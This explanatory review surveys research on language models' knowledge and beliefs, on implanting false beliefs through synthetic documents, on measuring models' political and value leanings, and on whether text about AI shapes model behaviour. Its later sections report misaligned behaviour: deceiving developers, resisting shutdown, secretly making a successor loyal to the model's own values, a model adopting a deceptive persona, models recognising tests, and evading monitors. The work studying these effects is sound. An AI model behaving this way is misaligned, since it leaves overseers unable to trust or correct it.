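Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks such as producing suitable text. They contrast this with the "worldly" knowledge of people, who have structured models of objects, places and causes. On their view, a language model may recover some worldly knowledge when a task, such as predicting the distances between cities, is hard to do without it.

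One objection is that "instrumental knowledge" already means something else in research on animals, namely an animal's grasp of what its own actions bring about. Experimenters test for it by training a rat to press a lever for a certain food, then making that food unpleasant to the rat away from the lever. If the rat then presses less, even when the lever delivers no food during the test, it has presumably learned which food the lever produces, because a mere habit of pressing would not have changed. Nothing in pretraining resembles this kind of learning, because the model only predicts text that somebody else wrote. Reinforcement learning comes closer, since the model's own responses affect the rewards.

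Critics also compare language models with maps and abacuses, which help people find their way or settle a debt but have no purposes of their own. On this view, the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the tool. The comparison is fair about purposes but weaker about abilities. A map can't combine two of its facts to answer a question, while Lindsey and colleagues observed Claude 3.5 Haiku combining "Dallas is in Texas" with "the capital of Texas is Austin".

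### Can text alone give meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between the words people use and what they intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on form, they say, has access only to the words, so it can't learn that relation.

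They illustrate the argument with a clever octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, which the octopus taps. In time it can predict one islander's replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller conclude that it could not give useful advice.

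Bender and Koller's argument is better read as being about what meaning is than about what models will fail to do. The easiest reply to it is that today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the web contains a lot of advice about bears, so a model may not need to grasp what a bear is to give a sensible answer. But if success on any task could be explained away like this, predicting that models will fail does not test much.

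In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Bachelor", for example, is connected with "unmarried" and "man", and text contains plenty of evidence about such connections. Some philosophers point out that people can also refer to things they have never encountered. A student who has read one sentence about Aristotle can refer to him because she uses a name that other people connected to him long ago. A model might inherit reference in the same way. One objection is that the student intends to use the name as others do, and nobody has shown that a model has such an intention.

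Experiments can show what a text-only model learns about the world. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the relations between colour words in such models partly matched the relations between the colours as people see them. This is evidence against the claim that text carries information only about text, but it would not persuade someone who defines meaning as a link to communicative intent. The original argument also does not cover models such as Apertus 1.5, whose training included images and audio.

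### Access to other people's knowledge

Another view is that models are useful sources of knowledge but don't themselves know anything. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare models with writing, print, libraries and markets, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking what a model knows is like asking what a library knows, and it is more useful to ask how well the model passes on what people have found out.

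Unlike a library, which keeps each claim with its author and title, a language model separates most facts from their sources. It may also invent an answer where a library would simply lack the book. Someone who learns a fact from a model is therefore relying on testimony without a source they can question, unless the model also searches for documents and cites them.

Models can also draw conclusions that no document in the training text states, as Treutlein and colleagues showed with the unnamed city that turned out to be Paris. Defenders of the comparison with cultural technologies can reply that markets do something similar, since a price combines information that no single trader has. Whether a market or a model therefore knows anything again depends on how we define knowledge, and a model could be a cultural technology and also have beliefs.

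### What would count as a belief?

Nearly all the definitions of knowledge include belief, and experiments reveal more about belief than about justification or meaning. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for judging whether a measurable feature of a model's internal state represents how true the model takes a statement to be.

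- **Accuracy:** The feature should usually distinguish true statements from false ones on subjects where the model could be expected to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** The values should fit together. A model that gives 0.8 to "the Space Needle is in Seattle" should give about 0.2 to the denial.
- **Uniformity:** The same feature should work for geography, chemistry and sport, and not need a new definition for each.
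- **Use:** The model's output should depend on the feature, so that changing it changes what the model says or does.

Researchers usually look for such a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in earlier work that two kinds of probe did badly on statements containing "not". A probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true is detecting something other than belief, even if it is accurate on simple sentences.

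Of the criteria, use most clearly separates belief from stored information, because a probe might read the height of the Space Needle from a vector that has no effect on the model's answer. The criteria have the advantage that one can apply them without deciding whether the model is conscious, but someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will regard them as criteria for something else.

### Experiments with false facts

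Researchers can also test belief by giving a model a false one. In a method Wang and colleagues developed in 2025, a model writes many varied documents that treat a false statement as true, and developers then train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues asked how deep such beliefs go in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each of 24 false statements, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used the same kind of training, reports a length of about 500 tokens per document. At that length, the 40,000 documents for each false statement contain about 20 million tokens, or one token for about every 300,000 in the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3.

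Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less compute: a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model, and AlphaEdit, a newer editing method related to ROME.

The researchers tested whether models applied a false fact in tasks where it mattered but was not mentioned. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The models trained on documents and the prompted models both usually answered in line with the false fact. A false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit performed poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the rest unchanged.

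This is a harder test than the one behind Budding's argument. An edit that carries over to other wordings of a sentence is evidence that those wordings share a mechanism, but it doesn't necessarily carry over to what the sentence implies. The variety of the documents seems to make the difference. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well, which agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found for their invented biographies.

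The researchers challenged the models' false beliefs in three ways. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the error in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. The prompted models abandoned the false belief when challenged, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the model arguing against them. More time to think made little difference. A version of Qwen3 with a false belief about cakes mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

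Beliefs that contradicted basic science were weaker. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of the correct inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticise a passage that stated the false law, it correctly identified the error. This behaviour is consistent with either believing the law in one setting and not in another, or having no settled belief. People's beliefs can be just as hard to describe, since a student may pass an exam on Newton's laws and still expect a heavier ball to fall faster.

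The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and then applied it to the implanted ones. Except for the most absurd statements, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, both in models trained on documents and in prompted models. But the prompted models abandoned the same claims under pressure, so the probe may be detecting only what a model is treating as true for the moment. This result alone is therefore weak evidence of belief.

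In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction in the model's internal space that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 true statements that needed no implanting. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 statements and tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false statement | Example | Escaped the stricter probe |
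|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | All |
| Plausible event before that date | A golfer turned down a move to a rival league in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Technical claim that sounds right | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | None |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

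The probe's ability to detect claims from the synthetic documents does not show that the model disbelieves them. The probe may have picked up on words that express surprise, which were more common in those documents than in ordinary web pages. But it also responded to features linked with hypothetical situations, which is harder to explain away. If a model represents a claim somewhat as it represents a supposition, it might be said to entertain the claim rather than believe it.

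Implanted facts can also differ from ordinary knowledge by coming up where they are irrelevant. The trained models tended to mention the false fact in reply to unrelated questions unless the training mix included the web pages and each synthetic document began with a special tag. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that this kind of training leaves readable traces in a model's internal states, and that ways of reducing these traces also affect how far the model adopts the false fact.

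A language model judged the answers in the behavioural tests, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones, which may make the models look more decided than they were. For recent events, the trained models declined to answer about 20 percent of the time and the original model about 50 percent. The statements were also isolated claims of fact, so the results may not extend to moral views or to large systems of connected beliefs.

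These experiments bear on the reliability of what a model stores, even though a false belief can't be knowledge on any definition that requires truth. The same procedure can implant a true statement or a plausible false one, and the model has little protection against the false one. A person who read thousands of articles with the same error would probably believe it too, unless she could test it herself, as she could test a claim about baking by making a cake. A model with no such check can hardly be more reliable about obscure matters than the documents it learned from.

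A model may not need to store a fact in its parameters to believe it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents about many false facts. Each document starts with a tag stating its false fact, so the model learns to treat whatever is in the tag as true. Researchers can then introduce a new false fact with only a line in the prompt. This worked almost as well as training on documents about that fact on some tests and fell short on others, but the share of answers that reflected belief kept rising as the number of facts in the training grew.

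## Do a model's opinions and values come from its training text?

A model's value preferences are its measured tendencies to favour some outcomes, opinions or ideals over others. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Training text affects these preferences. Further training on partisan text can shift a model's political answers, and reward models built on different base models can keep different leanings after identical training. It is much harder to identify which documents are responsible, partly because small changes to a question can change what a model appears to value.

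### Survey questions

Researchers often measure a model's opinions with questionnaires that pollsters wrote for people. The method took its standard form with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put these questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared their answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over.

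The models did not have to write anything. After each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option's letter as the next token, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared the result with people's answers:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

The distance is the smallest total shift that turns one set of answers into the other, where moving everything by one option counts as 1. Suppose 40 percent of people choose the first of four options, 30 percent the second, 20 percent the third and 10 percent the fourth. A model that always chooses the first option has a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so its alignment is 0.67. A model that gives each option 25 percent has a distance of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.83. A model with no opinion can therefore look more representative than one that always gives the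 most popular answer.

By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to liberal, educated people with high incomes, which roughly fits the published profile of the raters for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

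The political differences were fairly small. The base model davinci scored 0.772 for agreement with very conservative people and 0.768 with very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, scored lower with both groups, at 0.661 and 0.711, probably because it typically gave one option more than 99 percent of the probability. Democrats disagree with one another about Joe Biden, but this model's answers expressed approval of him almost every time. Its answers on religion agreed with conservatives, so a single label such as "liberal" does not describe all of its answers.

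A multiple-choice question can also elicit an opinion from a model that would avoid giving one in conversation. Developers encourage assistants not to take sides on contentious issues, but the models with feedback training chose the option to refuse as rarely as 1 or 2 percent of the time. A base model continues a questionnaire as it would any other text, so it might express different opinions when continuing a newspaper column.

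### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have what they call a value system, rather than just a set of unrelated survey answers. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

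They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Because models don't always choose the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is one unit ahead and the square root is 1, the model chooses x 84 percent of the time.

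A utility function fits a model's choices only if they are consistent. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot, its preferences form a cycle. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models the rate was below 1 percent, and a utility function described their choices better than it described those of smaller models. The pattern partly carried over to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, where the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

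The most striking results concern human lives. The researchers had models compare different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A weak preference can produce an exchange rate this high. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, b is 0.23 for Japan and 0 for the United States, and the square root in the earlier formula is 1. With equal numbers of lives at stake, the model would choose Japan only 59 percent of the time. But to make up the difference, 0.1 × ln N for the United States has to rise by 0.23, which takes ten times as many lives. In this invented case the exchange rate is high mainly because the model hardly responds to the number of lives.

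In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the country comparison on GPT-4o but changed the possible answers. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. With "No preference" as a fifth answer, it chose that answer for every pair of the 11 countries.

Mazeika and colleagues can reply that this result is to be expected. They had already noted that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked outright, as an assistant's developer would want it to. The forced choices still show which way the model leans when it has to pick, and the answers are too orderly to be noise. But if the leaning disappears whenever the model can be neutral, it is a poor guide to decisions in which the model could treat everyone alike. The new test also averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves and covered only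 the countries, so it doesn't bear on the consistency across the 500 outcomes.

### How the format changes the answer

Khan and colleagues also tested five leading models on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the countries was 0.114, and these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that on average. A finding that a model is closer to French than to Japanese opinion could therefore depend on which option came first.

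The models' answers to indirect questions were also unstable. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different values, such as individualism or collectivism. Their preferences on several values changed when the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, or told the models to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. People's answers also depend on such details, so this doesn't by itself show that models lack values, but it does mean that one question format is not enough to measure them.

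Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country did not make its answers match those of people there. On average, the distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. A software-optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave different countries similar scores, near the middle of the scale on nearly every cultural dimension, while the countries' real scores varied much more.

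Santurkar and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem by reordering the options and rewording the prompts, and their main results held. The two studies are compatible if shifts on individual questions largely cancel out when averaged over 1,498 questions. In that case, broad averages may be trustworthy even where single answers are not. Khan and colleagues say that surveys of models are not worthless, and suggest that researchers register their methods in advance so that they can't pick the format with the most dramatic result.

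Real conversations come closer to what users see, but users choose the topics. If half of a chatbot's users want help with business emails, its replies will mostly express values such as clarity and politeness. Comparisons between models would be misleading if their users ask about different things, as the PRISM participants did. A person or another language model also has to decide which value each reply expresses, and a model's own leanings may affect the result.

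### Training on partisan text

A direct way to test whether a model's opinions come from text is to train it further on opinionated text and measure its opinions again. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They collected six sets of text of similar size from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news sites and Reddit forums, then continued training a separate copy of each model on each set.

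The researchers tested the models with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements. It gives a social score from liberal to conservative and an economic score from left to right, each between −10 and 10. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose" filling the gap in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 generated a response to each statement, and another model classified whether the response agreed with the statement.

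Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Adding more partisan text and repeating it more often did not produce an extremist model, and Feng and colleagues suggest that leanings from the original training are hard to alter.

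The new leanings also affected tasks that did not ask for an opinion. The researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0 and 86.9. These differences are small, but each model outscored the other on the group one would expect from its training text.

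Only the added text differed, so this experiment is good evidence that text can change a model's opinions. It is weaker evidence about where a modern model's opinions come from, because the models were small, had already finished pretraining, and received the partisan text in one concentrated batch. Critics also say the Political Compass has vague statements and a libertarian slant.

### The politics of open corpora

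Modern corpora are too large to read in full, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the corpora of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their corpora do not overlap. They left out code and mathematics and had two language models label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label also covers documents with no political content.

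| Corpus | Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
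| Preference pairs (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every corpus leaned left, but the labels contain errors. In a test on news articles, the method missed 41 percent of the left-leaning articles and 25 percent of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the real imbalance is larger. It also wrongly labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as political. Since roughly 19 in 20 documents in these corpora are neutral, even a much lower error rate could account for many of the documents in the table. But Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, without using the labels, and found more from left-leaning outlets in the three corpora where they could check.

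They then compared text and models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. The score of a corpus on an issue is

(documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 0.5. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They phrased each statement in 72 ways and drew 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

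Across the eight issues, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their corpora, where 1 is a perfect match. The base version of Olmo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining corpus, so its opinions were present before post-training. For Pythia the correlation was 0.66, which could be due to chance, and the model gave many invalid answers. According to Ceron and colleagues, Xu and others reported a similarly strong match in 2025 for issues that had come before the US Supreme Court.

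A high correlation between a model's opinions and its own corpus does not show that the opinions came from that corpus, because the corpora resemble one another. Their scores on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.96. If the corpora of Falcon 2 and Olmo 3 are that similar, then Falcon 2, which has a correlation of 0.88 with its own corpus, must have a correlation of at least 0.71 with Olmo 3's, which it was never trained on. Eight issues are also very few data points. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associations, and that changing the text might not change the models in proportion.

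### Ten reward models and two favourite words

A different approach is to give two models the same preference data and see whether their original differences remain. Christian and colleagues began with ten leading open reward models, six built on versions of Meta's Llama and four on versions of Google's Gemma. In earlier work, the group had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

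To check whether this was a fluke, they used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups: agency words, which concern a person's own goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and ranked the words by the score each reward model gave them as answers.

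When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both distributions were normal, a random draw from the higher one would exceed a random draw from the lower one about 61 or 62 percent of the time.

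The preference is also relative, because Llama-based models still favoured communion among their highest-scoring words, though less strongly than Gemma-based models did. On average, the top ten words for a Gemma-based model included five words of communion and none of agency, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 of communion and 2.33 of agency.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. This suggests that the model wasn't simply scoring certain words highly in any context, since it would then have ranked them highly for both questions. In a second dictionary, which covers moral values, the rankings of words about care also reversed. Those of words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not, so the differences on those values are harder to interpret.

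The researchers then examined the language models themselves, using the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns. The same split between agency and communion appeared in both the pretrained versions and those with assistant training, so it was present before any reward model existed.

To compare more models, they scored every token by how much more one model favours it than another:

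score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in a Gemma model and q is its probability in a Llama model. If "Freedom" has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama, its score is 0.35 × log 6, or 0.63. If "Love" has a probability of 0.5 in Gemma and 0.1 in Llama, its score is −0.48. A junk token that neither model would ever produce might still be a thousand times more probable in one than in the other, but the first part of the formula keeps its score close to zero.

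"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The pairings are not fully independent, because they reuse the same three Gemma models. They also all rely on one question, and the models had assistant training. In one pairing, the token that Gemma favoured most strongly over Llama was the pair of asterisks that starts bold type, ahead of "Love". Differences between models in single tokens can therefore reflect formatting as well as values.

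### Does preference data remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed for roughly the first third of training, as Gemma's reward model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and Llama's raised its scores for words such as "families", but it stopped narrowing before it closed.

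The researchers also used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the difference, and they concluded that about 100,000 pairs or more were needed to mitigate it. With that much data, the reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, still differed from the other two, favouring communion more strongly than Gemma's did.

Two reward models from another group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues trained only small LoRA adapters, so their figure of 100,000 pairs might have been different if they had trained every parameter.

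If reward models do keep such leanings, the choice of base model can influence an assistant twice, because a reward model built on a base model similar to the assistant's may push the assistant further in the direction it already leans.

### From the base model to the documents

Both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so the gap between them must come from the starting models rather than the raters. This doesn't show that particular documents caused it. Meta and Google have not published the corpora of Llama and Gemma, so outsiders can't check whether one contains more text about liberty and the other more about family.

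The two base models differ in design and in how they divide text into tokens, as well as in their training documents. The comparison of pretrained versions also covered only one pair of models. A company's late pretraining data may include instructions and model-written answers, as Olmo 3's midtraining data does, so even a "pretrained" model may have learned some of an assistant's habits. Two companies could also filter much the same web pages differently and end up with different proportions of text. The models' values would then come partly from the people who selected the text.

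It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond single words. "Freedom" might refer to civil liberties or to a day off, and calling it the greatest thing ever doesn't imply any view on gun laws. Christian and colleagues report that earlier searches for high-scoring multi-token answers found similar patterns, but high-scoring phrases are still very different from advice to a user about whether to leave a job or a marriage.

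Other evidence suggests that models are becoming more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the reason, but did not test this. Similar post-training at different companies could have the same effect. The growing gap between "Freedom" and "Love" doesn't contradict their result, since two models can agree about most of 500 outcomes and still answer one question differently.

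Aydin and colleagues go further than this evidence when they argue, in an essay without experiments, that pretraining gives a model whatever values are implicit in the raw text. Researchers could test the claim by varying the share of documents that express a chosen value in an open corpus such as Dolma 3, then training otherwise identical models on each version. Feng and colleagues did something similar with small models that had already finished pretraining. Doing it from the start with a large model would cost far more, and researchers would have to measure the result in several question formats to be sure that a change in the model's answers wasn't just an effect of how they asked the question.

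## Do texts about AI change how AI systems behave?

Text about AI can change a model's behaviour, at least on test questions that resemble the text. It is much less certain that the change extends to realistic tasks or survives later training. To study the effect, researchers have changed the text of a corpus and trained otherwise similar models from scratch, an expensive experiment that research on political opinions lacks.

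### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The web contains many descriptions of AIs that do this, from films about murderous computers to technical papers about chatbots that cheat. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that such descriptions could help cause the same behaviour in models trained on them. He called this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

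The argument starts from next-token prediction, which trains a model to match the patterns in its corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages in which an AI learns that its owners are about to switch it off. The AI resists in 180 of the 200 passages from thrillers and in 40 of the 800 from manuals and news reports. A model that matched this corpus would make the AI resist in 22 percent of passages overall, but in 90 percent of those written like a thriller. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI. If it applies what it has learned about AIs to its own situation, it may resist too.

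Models can sometimes pick up a behaviour from a description of it in their training data. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions a model fine-tuned on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. The article also reports that while training Claude 4, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research, probably because its training data included published transcripts from that research.

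Turner himself told Transformer that the hypothesis was "pretty hypothetical". He finds it suspicious that models misbehave in so many of the ways people had predicted online. But the predictions may have been right, or researchers may mainly find the misbehaviour they look for.

### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis with the four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. They left the corpus unchanged for the first version and removed most text about AI for the second. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, which showed AIs behaving badly in the third version's corpus and well in the fourth's.

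The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. They put each question in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers.

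Other models wrote documents to match the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. Each of these questions had about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the good action, and about as many in which it chose the bad one. The documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The 1,503 questions based on the textbook had no matching documents.

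| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that had no documents of their own. The documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points, to 51 percent, on matching questions and not at all on the others. This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which the model learns to expect what the documents describe. If that were true, thousands of examples for every question should have pushed the rate well above 50 percent, which is what random guessing would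 give.

The filtering result is also hard to interpret. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as text about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, so the removal of stories about bad AIs may not be what caused the fall from 45 to 31 percent. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than those of the other versions, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

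All four versions had midtraining on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the test's format was not new to them. Picking the better of two written actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size can't carry out. The researchers trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they can't say how much the rates would vary between two runs on the same text.

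The close match between documents and questions may explain much of the success. Tice and colleagues also tested two kinds of fiction about good AIs, using filtered corpora. One was a set of classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The other was a collection of stories about a virtuous being with a newly invented name. Both did much worse than the documents written around the questions. The researchers say those documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason, though novels also use many tokens for scenery and plot. The textbook questions partly address this worry, but they cover the same dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

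### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the matching questions, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered version. Post-training did not improve the version trained on documents about aligned AIs, and its rate of misaligned choices tended to rise slightly. The researchers think this is because the safety examples dealt mainly with users who want dangerous information or abusive text, rather than with an AI that seeks power.

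The version with documents about misaligned AIs ended up better than the unfiltered version, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training suppresses bad behaviour more easily if the model already has a clear representation of it. But the result depends on when the documents appear. In an earlier draft, they added the documents only in midtraining, and that version was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, at 60 percent against 46 percent without a system prompt. In the later paper, some ways of adding the documents late also left a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

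Adding documents about aligned AIs only late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining chose misaligned actions 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for a model that had them only in a billion tokens of extra training at the very end, half of it synthetic documents. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

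Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. Filtering out text that describes how researchers monitor models might still help, because a model that has learned those methods may be better at evading them. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI security, told Transformer that a model without this text would have to work out for itself how to get round security measures, and would make more mistakes that people could catch.

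Tice and colleagues also claimed in the draft that further training on unrelated coding and multiple-choice questions made the models drift back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. They withdrew the claim after a test with about a hundred times more data gave negative results, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Their other findings also rest on single runs, although the differences on the main questions are much larger.

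### A test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on the same amount about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

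On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but all did well and the differences were smaller. On seven chat-based tests, the models trained on the two kinds of document mostly had similar scores. Both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents on every test, and clearly better on a test of blackmail. On a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on stories of misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on stories of aligned AIs. On agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, the average scores did not differ significantly.

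These results suggest that the subject of the documents can matter more than how the AIs in them behave. OpenAI proposes that any text about misalignment makes the concept more prominent in the model, which then learns good behaviour more readily during reinforcement learning. Another possibility, with some support, is that the documents make models better at recognising a test. According to Transformer, Redwood Research reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly mentioned being tested over 80 percent of the time in some evaluations, while Sonnet 4 inferred it less than 10 percent of the time. Redwood thought the likely cause was exposure to such evaluations in training.

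The experiment covered only one kind of document, and OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few or may have come too late. It is still a stricter test than the original, because the documents were not drawn from the chat and agentic tests.

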